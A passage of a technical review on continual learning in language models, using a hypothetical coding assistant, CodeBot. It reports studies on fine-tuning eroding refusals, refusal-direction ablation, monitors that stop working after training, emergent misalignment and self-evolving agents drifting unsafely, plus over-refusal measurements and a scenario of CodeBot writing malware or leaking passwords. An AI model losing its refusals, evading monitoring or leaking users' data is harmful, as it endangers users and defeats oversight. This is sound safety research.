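A further experiment tested the notes separately from the rest of the agents' experience. Agents started every task afresh but received cards summarising earlier experiments from either the same stream or an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the relevant and unrelated cards improved the final result by similar amounts, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't come from the specific lessons. Some cards did harm, such as very specific ones that led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

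### Finding the harmful notes

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how common such harm is. They took the notes that four existing memory systems had written, split them into single claims, and removed one claim at a time. The effect of claim a is

Δ(a) = average over later tasks of [score with all claims − score with all claims except a].

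A claim counted as harmful if its effect was negative and the 95% confidence interval from five paired runs excluded zero. By this standard, 12% to 33% of claims were harmful, depending on the system and the type of task. Mem0, a general-purpose memory, had the lowest rates, and systems that turn experience into reusable skills had the highest. Some harmful claims had become outdated, and others relied on information the agent would not have next time. Chance would account for a few of these findings, but probably not most.

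This kind of audit would be almost impossible if lessons were stored across shared weights, but it can miss harm when claims overlap. Suppose CodeBot's memory has two notes that both contain an instruction to skip security checks on internal tools. Removing either one doesn't change CodeBot's behavior, because the other remains, so both look harmless. Two notes that are harmless alone can also do damage together. Removing either would then reveal the problem but make that note look like the sole cause.

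Huang and Ma also propose a system, RIKA, that decides which claims an agent may use. If an agent inspects a database and sees that a table stores times in milliseconds, RIKA adds that claim to the agent's notes at once. It adds a broader claim, such as a rule about which orders count as revenue, only when supporting pieces of evidence outnumber opposing ones by three. Later evidence can remove a claim, and RIKA forgets claims that stay below the threshold for too long. On six streams of tasks, RIKA had the highest overall score with each of four models. The score fell on all three streams where the team tested admitting every claim immediately.

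RIKA stores each claim with its source and evidence, which is close to what auditability requires. But its rule for admitting claims tests whether a claim is supported, not whether acting on it is safe. For example, CodeBot could gather plenty of evidence that users who say they test security are satisfied when given exploit code. A developer would need a separate safety check before admitting such a claim.

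### Whether weights have to change

Text memory is much easier to inspect than changes to the weights, so it would be the obvious choice if it worked as well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by a team based largely at Berkeley, provides the most direct comparison, testing eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged and edit text that goes into every prompt. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best versions, while ACE maintains a playbook of notes.

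In the first test, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA improved finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern. SDFT, the self-distillation method described above, was the only one to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned these changes better than any other method, but its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA left the weights unchanged, so the new instructions must have interfered with the model's use of what it already knew. This forgetting is easy to reverse, since deleting the instructions restores the original model. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, though this version used the previous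 stage's model as the teacher and gave it no demonstrations. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, learned some of the changes without a drop in its score on unchanged facts.

The third test was to predict whether a company's share price would rise after its annual report. The text methods and GRPO got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT improved from a baseline of about 50% to about 62%. Share prices are so noisy that this test deserves less weight than the others.

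The fourth experiment is more favourable to storing learning as text. An agent had to complete chains of actions in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training an 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's work raised its success from zero to 40%. Both methods helped, but they were tested on different models, so the results don't show which is better.

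*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that editing prompts is not enough in most settings. This seems right for the systems tested, but the results don't establish that it holds for others. The main comparison used one fairly small model with its reasoning mode off, and larger models may make better use of notes. GEPA and ACE also put everything into one piece of text. A memory that retrieves only relevant notes could keep its finance lessons while biology lessons were added, and would probably forget much less.

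Lin and colleagues give a better reason for changing weights, which is that some lessons are hard to look up. A programmer who has fixed a thousand bugs gets better at noticing what is wrong with unfamiliar code, and it isn't clear which notes would give CodeBot that ability or when it should retrieve them. Notes also take computation every time the model processes them. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so adding 5,000 tokens of notes to each would mean processing 2 trillion extra tokens a day, though storing intermediate results could reduce the computation. Learning in the weights adds little or no computation to each request.

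The tool-use test described above, however, showed that a capable model can do a lot with the right text. RIKA's notes improved the overall results of all four models that Huang and Ma tested. Developers can also move notes to a new model, whereas an adapter or memory slot works only with the model it was trained for. That matters when companies replace their models every few months. But notes don't always help. Gemini 3 Flash played poker worse with every memory system in the RIKA tests than it did with no memory.

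Text memory can probably replace weight updates for facts, preferences and procedures that are easy to write down and easy to recognise as relevant. It is less likely to replace them for skills that come from many weak signals, although the evidence for this is thin. None of these studies ran a convincing test, which would give one strong model months of the same work and compare good retrieval with good weight updates at equal total cost.

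### What separation offers inspection and rollback

The main benefit of separate parts is that the developer can get the tested model back. If CodeBot's developer removes an adapter or a file of notes, exactly the checkpoint that passed the tests remains, and the old results apply again. The developer can also log which part was active for each request and store old versions in little space. For example, changing 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each affects about half a million numbers, whose old values take up about one megabyte at two bytes per number.

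Removing one lesson is harder than removing them all. If a slot changed on Monday and again on Thursday, restoring its value from before Monday also erases Thursday's lesson. Progressive networks have a similar problem, since column 5 receives outputs from column 2 and may stop working without it. In PackNet, later tasks depend on weights that were frozen after earlier tasks. A developer can safely remove the newest part, but removing an older one may mean retraining everything built on it. Methods that delete data by retraining only the affected part therefore work best when the parts don't build on each other.

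When new learning is stored in separate parts, an inspector can read a part's contents only if it is text memory. If CodeBot behaves badly only when a certain adapter is active, the inspector knows where the fault is, but not what the adapter learned or from which conversations. Finding that out still requires a record of the training data.

Testing parts separately also provides little evidence about how they behave together. Suppose CodeBot refuses a malware request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the tested checkpoint gives the request a score of 3. Two adapters, one trained to keep answers short and the other to follow a team's instructions closely, each lower the score by 2. With either adapter alone, the score is 1 and CodeBot refuses, but with both it is −1 and CodeBot writes the malware. Each adapter passed its test, and removing either one would fix the problem, so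 blaming just one would be misleading.

Real interactions could be harder to predict, because the effects of adapters don't simply add up in a deep network. With 20 adapters, a developer could test all 190 pairs, but there are more than a million possible combinations. Notes allow even more combinations, since a memory may hold hundreds of them and retrieve a different selection for each request. Restricting how many parts can be active at once would make testing easier, but would also limit how much of its learning CodeBot could use on any one request.

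## Experiments on safety behaviour under repeated updates

The experiments described so far mostly measured whether a model kept its skills and knowledge. A model can also stop refusing harmful requests, even when it is trained on harmless data.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on small datasets, sent them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, but taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which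 developers use to make models more helpful, also weakened refusals, though less severely.

Both models are long out of date, but the obedience result fits CodeBot's situation well. A filter that removed every conversation with harmful content would still leave thousands in which users rewarded CodeBot for doing as it was told.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training on ordinary data might make a model less safe. One is that the model might forget its safety training, which methods against forgetting should help prevent. The other is that helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. If so, protecting refusals could make the model less helpful.

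Researchers therefore need two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question to CodeBot about how to kill a frozen process. Neither measurement means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and one that complies with everything never over-refuses.

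### Safety training as the first task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, paired with helpful answers. They then trained it on a user's data, which was either maths problems, film reviews to label as positive or negative, or programming exercises. In a further test, harmful questions and answers made up a tenth of the user's data.

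The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. A-GEM and Dark Experience Replay could use stored safety examples equal to 5% of the user's data. For each weight, model merging compared the changes from the original model after each of the two training stages and kept the larger one.

| Protection | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
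|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Model merging | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

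Learning maths made the unprotected model comply with two-thirds of harmful requests. Both methods in the table that used stored safety examples almost entirely prevented this on clean data. A-GEM's success is surprising, since it barely helped in the CIFAR-10 test. It did better here possibly because it had to protect only one old task through one update. A-GEM did worse on poisoned data, where the new examples directly contradicted the stored ones.

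Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did poorly on both safety and task learning. The attack success rate was high after maths training, and after code training the model solved only 8.5% of programming problems, compared with 20.7% without protection.

The figures for Learning without Forgetting are identical for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, so one set may be a mistake. When harmful material made up 20% of the maths data, the method's attack success rate rose to 55.6%. The rate for Dark Experience Replay was 3.5%, and 4.8% when the harmful share was 30%. Storing 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised its attack success rate on the poisoned maths data only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

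Dark Experience Replay also made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on poisoned data, models with this protection refused 9% to 16% of such requests, compared with about 1% for unprotected models. Alssum and colleagues also tried the method on maths, where attack success was 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

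These results support the view that much of the damage is forgetting and that a small store of safety examples can prevent most of it. But each model went through only one update after its safety training.

### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied longer sequences. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks: code, summaries of German news articles and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They ran all six possible task orders without any protection. After every task, they tested the model on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

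Attack success was higher at the end than at the start in every order. On average, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across orders, although every version had trained on the same material.

Much of this variation depended on which task came last. Attacks on Mistral succeeded 75% of the time on average when the sequence ended with science questions, 68% when it ended with summaries and 63% when it ended with code. For Llama, the figures were 48%, 31% and 22%. Yet science questions were not especially harmful in themselves, since training a fresh Llama on them raised attack success by less than 5 points. The same training added 13 or 22 points when it followed the other two tasks, depending on their order.

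A developer therefore has to test the model after each update, in the order the updates are applied. Testing each update separately on the original checkpoint isn't enough, because an update that looks nearly harmless there may do much more damage to a model that has already changed. Testing every possible order isn't practical either, since ten updates can be applied in more than 3.6 million orders.

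Testing only after the final update could also miss greater vulnerability in earlier versions. In one task order, Mistral's attack success rate reached 72.9% after two tasks, then fell to 57.9% after the third without any attempt at repair. If a customer had received malware from the middle version, testing the final one would have understated how vulnerable the model was at the time.

Attack success also rose when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models only on code. After three batches in a row, with 5,000 examples in total, it had risen by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. This is closer to what CodeBot would go through than training on varied tasks.

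### Supplied answers or the original model's outputs

To prevent this damage, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked similar, with helpful answers. They compared training on the supplied answers (plain replay), matching the original model's outputs (Dark Experience Replay), doing both (DER++) and using no protection.

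The table shows final results in per cent, averaged over three of the six orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are sets of harmless requests that look harmful, and those in OR-Bench-hard are particularly difficult.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Before any update | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | No protection | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
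| Mistral 7B | Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Original outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before any update | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | No protection | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original outputs | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

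Supplied answers reduced the success of attacks on Mistral by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal on the harder benchmark by 53.4 points. Matching the original outputs changed attack success by only 5.4 points and over-refusal by only 5.1 points.

The Llama results also show that measuring only over-refusal can be misleading. Without protection, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which looks like an improvement, but the update also made the model about six times as likely to comply with harmful requests.

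A rough way to check whether the supplied answers taught Mistral to judge requests better, or just to refuse more, is to subtract its over-refusal rate from the share of harmful requests it didn't comply with. On OR-Bench-hard, this gap was 35 points before training and 33 after, so Mistral had become more cautious without getting better at telling difficult cases apart. On the easier XSTest requests, the gap grew from 43 to 71 points, which is a real improvement. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests a tester chooses.

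Matching the original outputs seems the better default for a system that has already passed its safety tests. It is similar to the separate penalty on safety prompts suggested above, with the original model as a fixed reference. Even a change towards more refusals is drift, and customers would soon notice if CodeBot began to refuse two-thirds of difficult but harmless requests. But Mistral complied with about half of harmful requests before any update and nearly as many afterwards, so a developer would need to fix such a model before release.

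The mix of examples in the replay store also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples with the combined method, in two orders on Mistral. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while attack success rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other. Other mixtures might do better, but they didn't test them.

None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, while the success rate of attacks on it ranged from 1% to 70%. The main comparison used one random seed for each order. The team repeated one order with three seeds, and the differences between methods were much larger than the variation between runs. A smaller check on Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

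### An internal signal that failed as a guide

Safety testing would be much cheaper if a developer could measure something inside the model instead of generating and judging hundreds of answers. One candidate is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers record a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt) and calculate

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

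Researchers can remove a model's refusal direction r from every activation x by replacing x with x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models. However, a model may become unsafe even if its refusal direction hasn't moved.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, by contrast, found that models could differ widely in how often they complied with harmful requests even when the direction had turned by a similar amount. They measured the turn using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Mistral, the similarity to the original direction fell to 0.737 without protection and to 0.718 with supplied answers. Both are turns of over 40 degrees, but one model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%.

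Keeping the direction nearly unchanged also did not ensure similar over-refusal rates. Matching the original outputs gave a similarity of 0.976 and 18.1% over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard, while the combined method gave 0.960 and 60.5%.

The direction can also stop controlling refusals. In the original Llama, removing it eliminated 69% of refusals, but after training on supplied answers, removing the updated model's own direction eliminated only 6%. The updated model still refused harmful requests, but through some mechanism that this measurement didn't capture.

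The test used 60 prompts and only one layer in each model, so a different layer or a combination of directions might work better. Until someone finds a measurement that does, developers will have to test the model's behaviour directly. The Llama result is also an example of the problem with monitors described earlier, since a measurement that worked on the original model stopped working after training.

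### Protecting refusals in other ways

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines several protections. It uses Fisher information to find the directions in an adapter's weights that matter most for safety, and largely prevents new training from moving the weights in those directions. A KL penalty also keeps the model's outputs on safety examples close to those of the previous version. After training on each new subject, the system tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it briefly trains the model on safety examples and tests it again.

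In the SafeAnchor experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor, and the model learned the new subjects almost as well. SafeAnchor's repair step ran three times in 15 updates. This is a small working version of the cycle of testing, correcting and retesting proposed in the theoretical argument.

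However, the safety score is an average of refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33 points, so at least 14 of the 48 points lost without protection must come from worse truthfulness or more bias. None of the eight benchmarks measures over-refusal, so it isn't clear whether SafeAnchor avoids this side effect of training on supplied refusals.

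The comparison with simple replay is also hard to interpret. When Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into each task, the final score was only 64.8, but in another experiment a similar share of supplied answers almost eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral. The experiments used different safety examples and different measures, and either difference could explain the contrast.

A developer could also leave out the training examples that damage safety most. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of each example's gradient. A large gradient generally means that the expected answer is far from what the model would have said. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions selected by gradient size. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when the selected examples had the largest gradients, but only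 to 5.8% when their gradients were near the median.

They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence, using only the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median. Compared with training on all the data, this reduced average attack success from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3. Training on a random 20% gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8% respectively, so some of the benefit came from training on less data. Attack success varied widely between stages of training, and selecting the examples took 51% more computation.

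The method needs no safety examples, but the large-gradient examples it filters out may also be the ones CodeBot could learn most from, such as a correction about a library it has never seen. The filter could also weaken over time. As a model drifts, answers that once differed sharply from its own produce smaller gradients, so bad examples might get through.

Bach and colleagues found large gradients especially in tasks with very short answers, because a chat model normally writes longer ones. This might help explain why science questions did so much damage in the six-order experiment. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, since one-word labels for film reviews did little damage to LLaMA2-7B, as did science questions to a fresh Llama 3.

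Their results for EWC were mixed. It cut average attack success in Qwen2.5 from 36.7% to 17.4%. In Llama 3.1, it lowered attack success from 44.2% to 40.2% on one benchmark but raised it from 27.8% to 31.0% on HarmBench. Together with the results from *Unforgotten Safety*, this suggests that developers shouldn't rely on EWC alone to preserve refusals.

### Robots that must not spill the coffee

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because researchers can count every violation of a safety rule during training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on three simulated robots. Two had to run below a speed limit while losing and regaining their legs. The third, a robot arm, had to push a button and close a drawer and a tap without tipping over a mug of coffee.

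EWC alone did not keep the robots safe. It lowered the total safety cost only from 7,368 to 6,423 in the cheetah-like robot, and raised it from 9,181 to 11,062 in the four-legged "ant". By protecting the weights that earned rewards on old tasks, EWC could even help a robot keep breaking the speed limit. A variant that gave less protection to weights associated with violations didn't reliably help either.

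Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward, which makes obeying the rule part of the task that EWC protects. It cut the cheetah's safety cost to 393 but also reduced its reward by about a fifth. For the robot arm, the safety cost fell from 112,210 to 25,014, but the success rate fell from 89% to 14%. The arm's safety cost may have fallen partly because it rarely completed the task.

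Violations also tended to rise when the task changed, although the safety rule stayed the same. One established safe-learning method had a burst of violations when the arm moved to a new task and another when it later returned to that task. A deployed learner may therefore need the closest monitoring just after its work changes. These robots are far simpler than language models, and the system signalled when each task began, as in many of the experiments above.

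### Misbehaviour that refusal tests miss

A model can keep refusing malware requests and still become unsafe. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice. CodeBot could face a milder version of this problem, since users sometimes accept code without noticing its security flaws. It isn't clear whether accidental flaws would have the same effect as deliberately insecure examples.

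Later work has begun to explain why this misbehaviour is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset. They found no strong case in which a model learned the material equally well but stayed better aligned in general. Changing the schedule therefore doesn't seem a promising remedy, at least for that dataset.

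They also compared activations before and after training. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated test prompts, which fits the idea that narrow training changes something general in the model. Activations from before the training could also help predict which questions the model would later answer badly. If this holds more widely, developers could use it to choose tests before an update.

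Harmful drift can weaken a system's refusals even when its weights are frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that improve themselves through experience, including some built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. Safety behaviour degraded as agents accumulated memories, and some agents introduced vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. None of the training methods in this section would protect an agent from drift caused by its memories.

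### From three updates to thousands

The language-model experiments used at most four successive updates, so they can't establish what happens over hundreds, and neither can the replay experiments. Attack success might keep rising, the protection might weaken, or over-refusal might increase until the system became useless.

The models trained on several tasks in sequence were all open models with 4 to 9 billion weights. It would be risky to assume that larger models are more stable, because Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models tended more strongly to return to their pre-training behaviour. However, most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which generally caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the studies described earlier. A system like Composer might therefore lose its refusals more slowly, but nobody has published an equivalent safety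 experiment on it.

The tests cover a small part of safety. They mostly use fixed lists of direct requests, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to each refusal. Software judges the answers, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that nobody checked it for errors in their study. Even if a model handled 240 requests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), assuming real requests resemble those in the test. At that rate, a model that received a million malicious requests a year would comply with about 12,000 of them.

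## Experiments on tracing, reversing and deleting what was learned

When a safety test fails, someone has to find the update responsible and undo it. Suppose that on day 100 an inspector learns that CodeBot has been putting one customer's password into other customers' code, and she suspects a lesson from day 10. She needs five things:

- an identifiable version, so that she knows which weights wrote the code
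- a log of the updates that produced those weights
- the origin of the data in each update
- a way to reproduce an update, to check that the log is true
- a way to reverse it

### Identifying and rerunning an update

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If a developer publishes the hash of every checkpoint it tests, an inspector can confirm that the weights she is inspecting are the tested ones. But *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) points out that an operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash can change both, so someone else should hold the hashes.

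The same preprint tests a fairly complete audit trail. During training, the system saves hashed checkpoints and writes a 32-byte record for every small batch, including its random seed, learning rate and place in the sequence. A separate list names the examples in each batch. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the records and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Checkpoints therefore take up most of the storage. Saving one for each of Composer's roughly 1,750 updates a year would take about 19 terabytes for a model of this size.

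Abdullah X then reran the training from the log. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model matched the original, and so did the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. These averages matter for a system that will go on learning, because two models with identical weights but different averages can diverge at the next update. Each run used a single GPU and fixed software. The experiment did not cover training on many GPUs, as is done for large models, where differences in the order of additions can change the rounding.

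An inspector could use such a rerun to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a check that needs less computation. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the inspector reruns only some of the steps between them, allowing for small numerical differences. Other researchers later found ways to forge these proofs. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the listed data lead to these weights. Abdullah X stresses that the weights can't prove that a model never used a particular record, so the evidence has to come from the procedure.

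### Tracing an output to its source

If the list of examples also records who supplied each one and on what terms, the inspector can trace any update to its sources (data lineage). The list can conflict with deletion if an example's identifier reveals a person's identity, so Abdullah X suggests coded identifiers that only a key holder can link to a person.

From lineage, the inspector might learn that the day-10 update used 5,000 conversations, but not which of them taught CodeBot the password. Data attribution tries to identify them, most simply by looking for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. It should be good at finding a leaked password, but it is less suited to code, because a model can copy a program and rename its variables. In tests for *Efficient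 and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace had an advantage on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, because every renamed variable broke the match.

Influence functions instead estimate what would have happened without a given example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. If a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a given output by roughly

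(1/n) · g_outᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where g_out and g_z are the gradients on the output and on the example, and H is the curvature of the training loss, as in the derivation of elastic weight consolidation. With a single weight, gradients of 3 and 4, a curvature of 2 and 1,000 examples, the loss rises by 0.006. A rise means that the example had made the output more likely.

The formula assumes that training has converged to a minimum, but in a continual learner an early example also influences the model through its effect on every later update. Some methods instead track influence over the course of training, which is another reason to keep checkpoints.

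Evaluators can check attribution scores by retraining models on random subsets of the data and comparing the results with the scores' predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes earlier findings as conflicting, since simple keyword search beat gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and lost on others. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes keyword search as a baseline. *Under the Influence* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that earlier evaluations on pre-training data did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the relevant property. If the inspector asks why CodeBot wrote an insecure payment form, the top examples might involve payment forms but contain no security flaw. She should treat the scores as leads and check them by rerunning the update without the suspected examples.

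### Comparing the model before and after

An inspector could also examine what an update changed inside the model. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, researchers have identified the 50 internal features that implement refusal. A developer could then check those features after every batch of updates, which might reveal damage before it showed in behaviour. Barez says that mature tools for tracking features through learning don't exist yet. Internal measurements can also miss large differences in behaviour, as the refusal-direction result described above shows.

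There is better evidence that internal comparisons can catch incomplete deletion. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared models' internal representations before and after unlearning. Small changes near the output layer could make a model do badly on questions about the material it was meant to forget, so the material would seem to be gone, while the underlying features stayed intact. Internal comparison therefore seems useful for flagging incomplete deletion, but it is not yet a sound basis for approving an update.

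### Exact deletion by retraining a part

The surest way to delete an example is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each with no information shared between them, and combines their answers by vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

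With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. If K requests arrive together and fall at random among S shards, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

If 20 deletion requests fall at random across 20 shards, they touch about 13 different shards, so handling them together means retraining about 64% of the shards (1 − 0.95²⁰). Handling them one at a time would mean retraining 5% of the shards 20 times, which is as much work as retraining everything once. Collecting requests therefore saves about a third of the work, but people wait longer for their data to be deleted.

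SISA also divides each shard into slices. The developer adds one slice at a time to the training data and saves a checkpoint before each, so retraining can start just before the slice with the deleted example. On average this makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast, because SISA trains again on all the earlier slices whenever it adds a new one.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the right answer was among the model's top five guesses) fell by more than 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each class. Starting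 from an already trained model greatly reduced this loss, to less than 1 point in a test with 10 shards.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds when deletion requests don't depend on how the model behaves. But users might well ask for deletion because they saw CodeBot reveal something. For such cases, the paper offers a modified version in which the developer draws the shards independently of one another.

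Having 20 full language models vote on every answer would take a lot of compute, but a developer could instead train 20 adapters on one frozen model. Abdullah X cites S3T, a 2025 system that isolates data in a sequence of small added components. This approach covers only what the system learned after release, because the frozen model retains what it learned from its own training data.

### Why order makes deletion harder

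Unlike SISA's shards, a continual learner's daily updates depend on one another, because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. A lesson from day 10 therefore affects every later update. To remove it exactly on day 100, the developer has to go back to the checkpoint from before day 10, leave out the lesson and rerun the 90 days that followed.

The amount of training to rerun grows quickly with the number of deletion requests, because the rerun must start from the earliest deleted item in the training sequence. If m deletions fall at random in the sequence, the earliest comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through. Even with a checkpoint just before that point, the developer must rerun on average about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is 50% for one deletion and 95% for 20.

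Abdullah X's tests show the same pattern. For a small model, deleting 1% of the examples from late in training required rerunning 41% of the steps. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, deleting a random 5% required restarting training from the beginning. The deletion was exact, but the rerun took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183.

Shards would help here too. Suppose CodeBot's developer splits its users among 20 adapters, each with its own 100-day history. Removing one lesson from day 10 would require rerunning 90 days of training for one adapter, or 4.5% of the total. By the same formulas, handling 20 random deletions together would require rerunning about 37% of the training instead of 95%. However, each adapter would learn from only a twentieth of the users.

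The developer also has to decide what "the model without this lesson" means. Abdullah X keeps the original training schedule and gives each deleted example a weight of zero. A developer could instead remove the examples and close the gaps, which uses the same remaining data but produces different model weights because it changes which examples share a batch. Either approach can be correct, so an audit should state which one the developer promised.

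Removing a lesson is harder when the system's own behaviour shapes its later data. If CodeBot learned the password on day 10, it may have suggested code containing the password on day 40, and a user may have accepted it. If so, the day-40 conversation is in the log, and CodeBot will learn the password again in a rerun that leaves out only the day-10 lesson. The developer also has to trace and remove later data that came from the lesson. Even then, the rerun uses what people said to a CodeBot that had learned the lesson, and nobody can know what they would have said to one that hadn't.

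### Removing knowledge without retraining

Because exact deletion takes a lot of compute, most work on deletion in language models uses approximate unlearning, which only tries to come close to a model retrained without the deleted data. The usual starting point is gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely.

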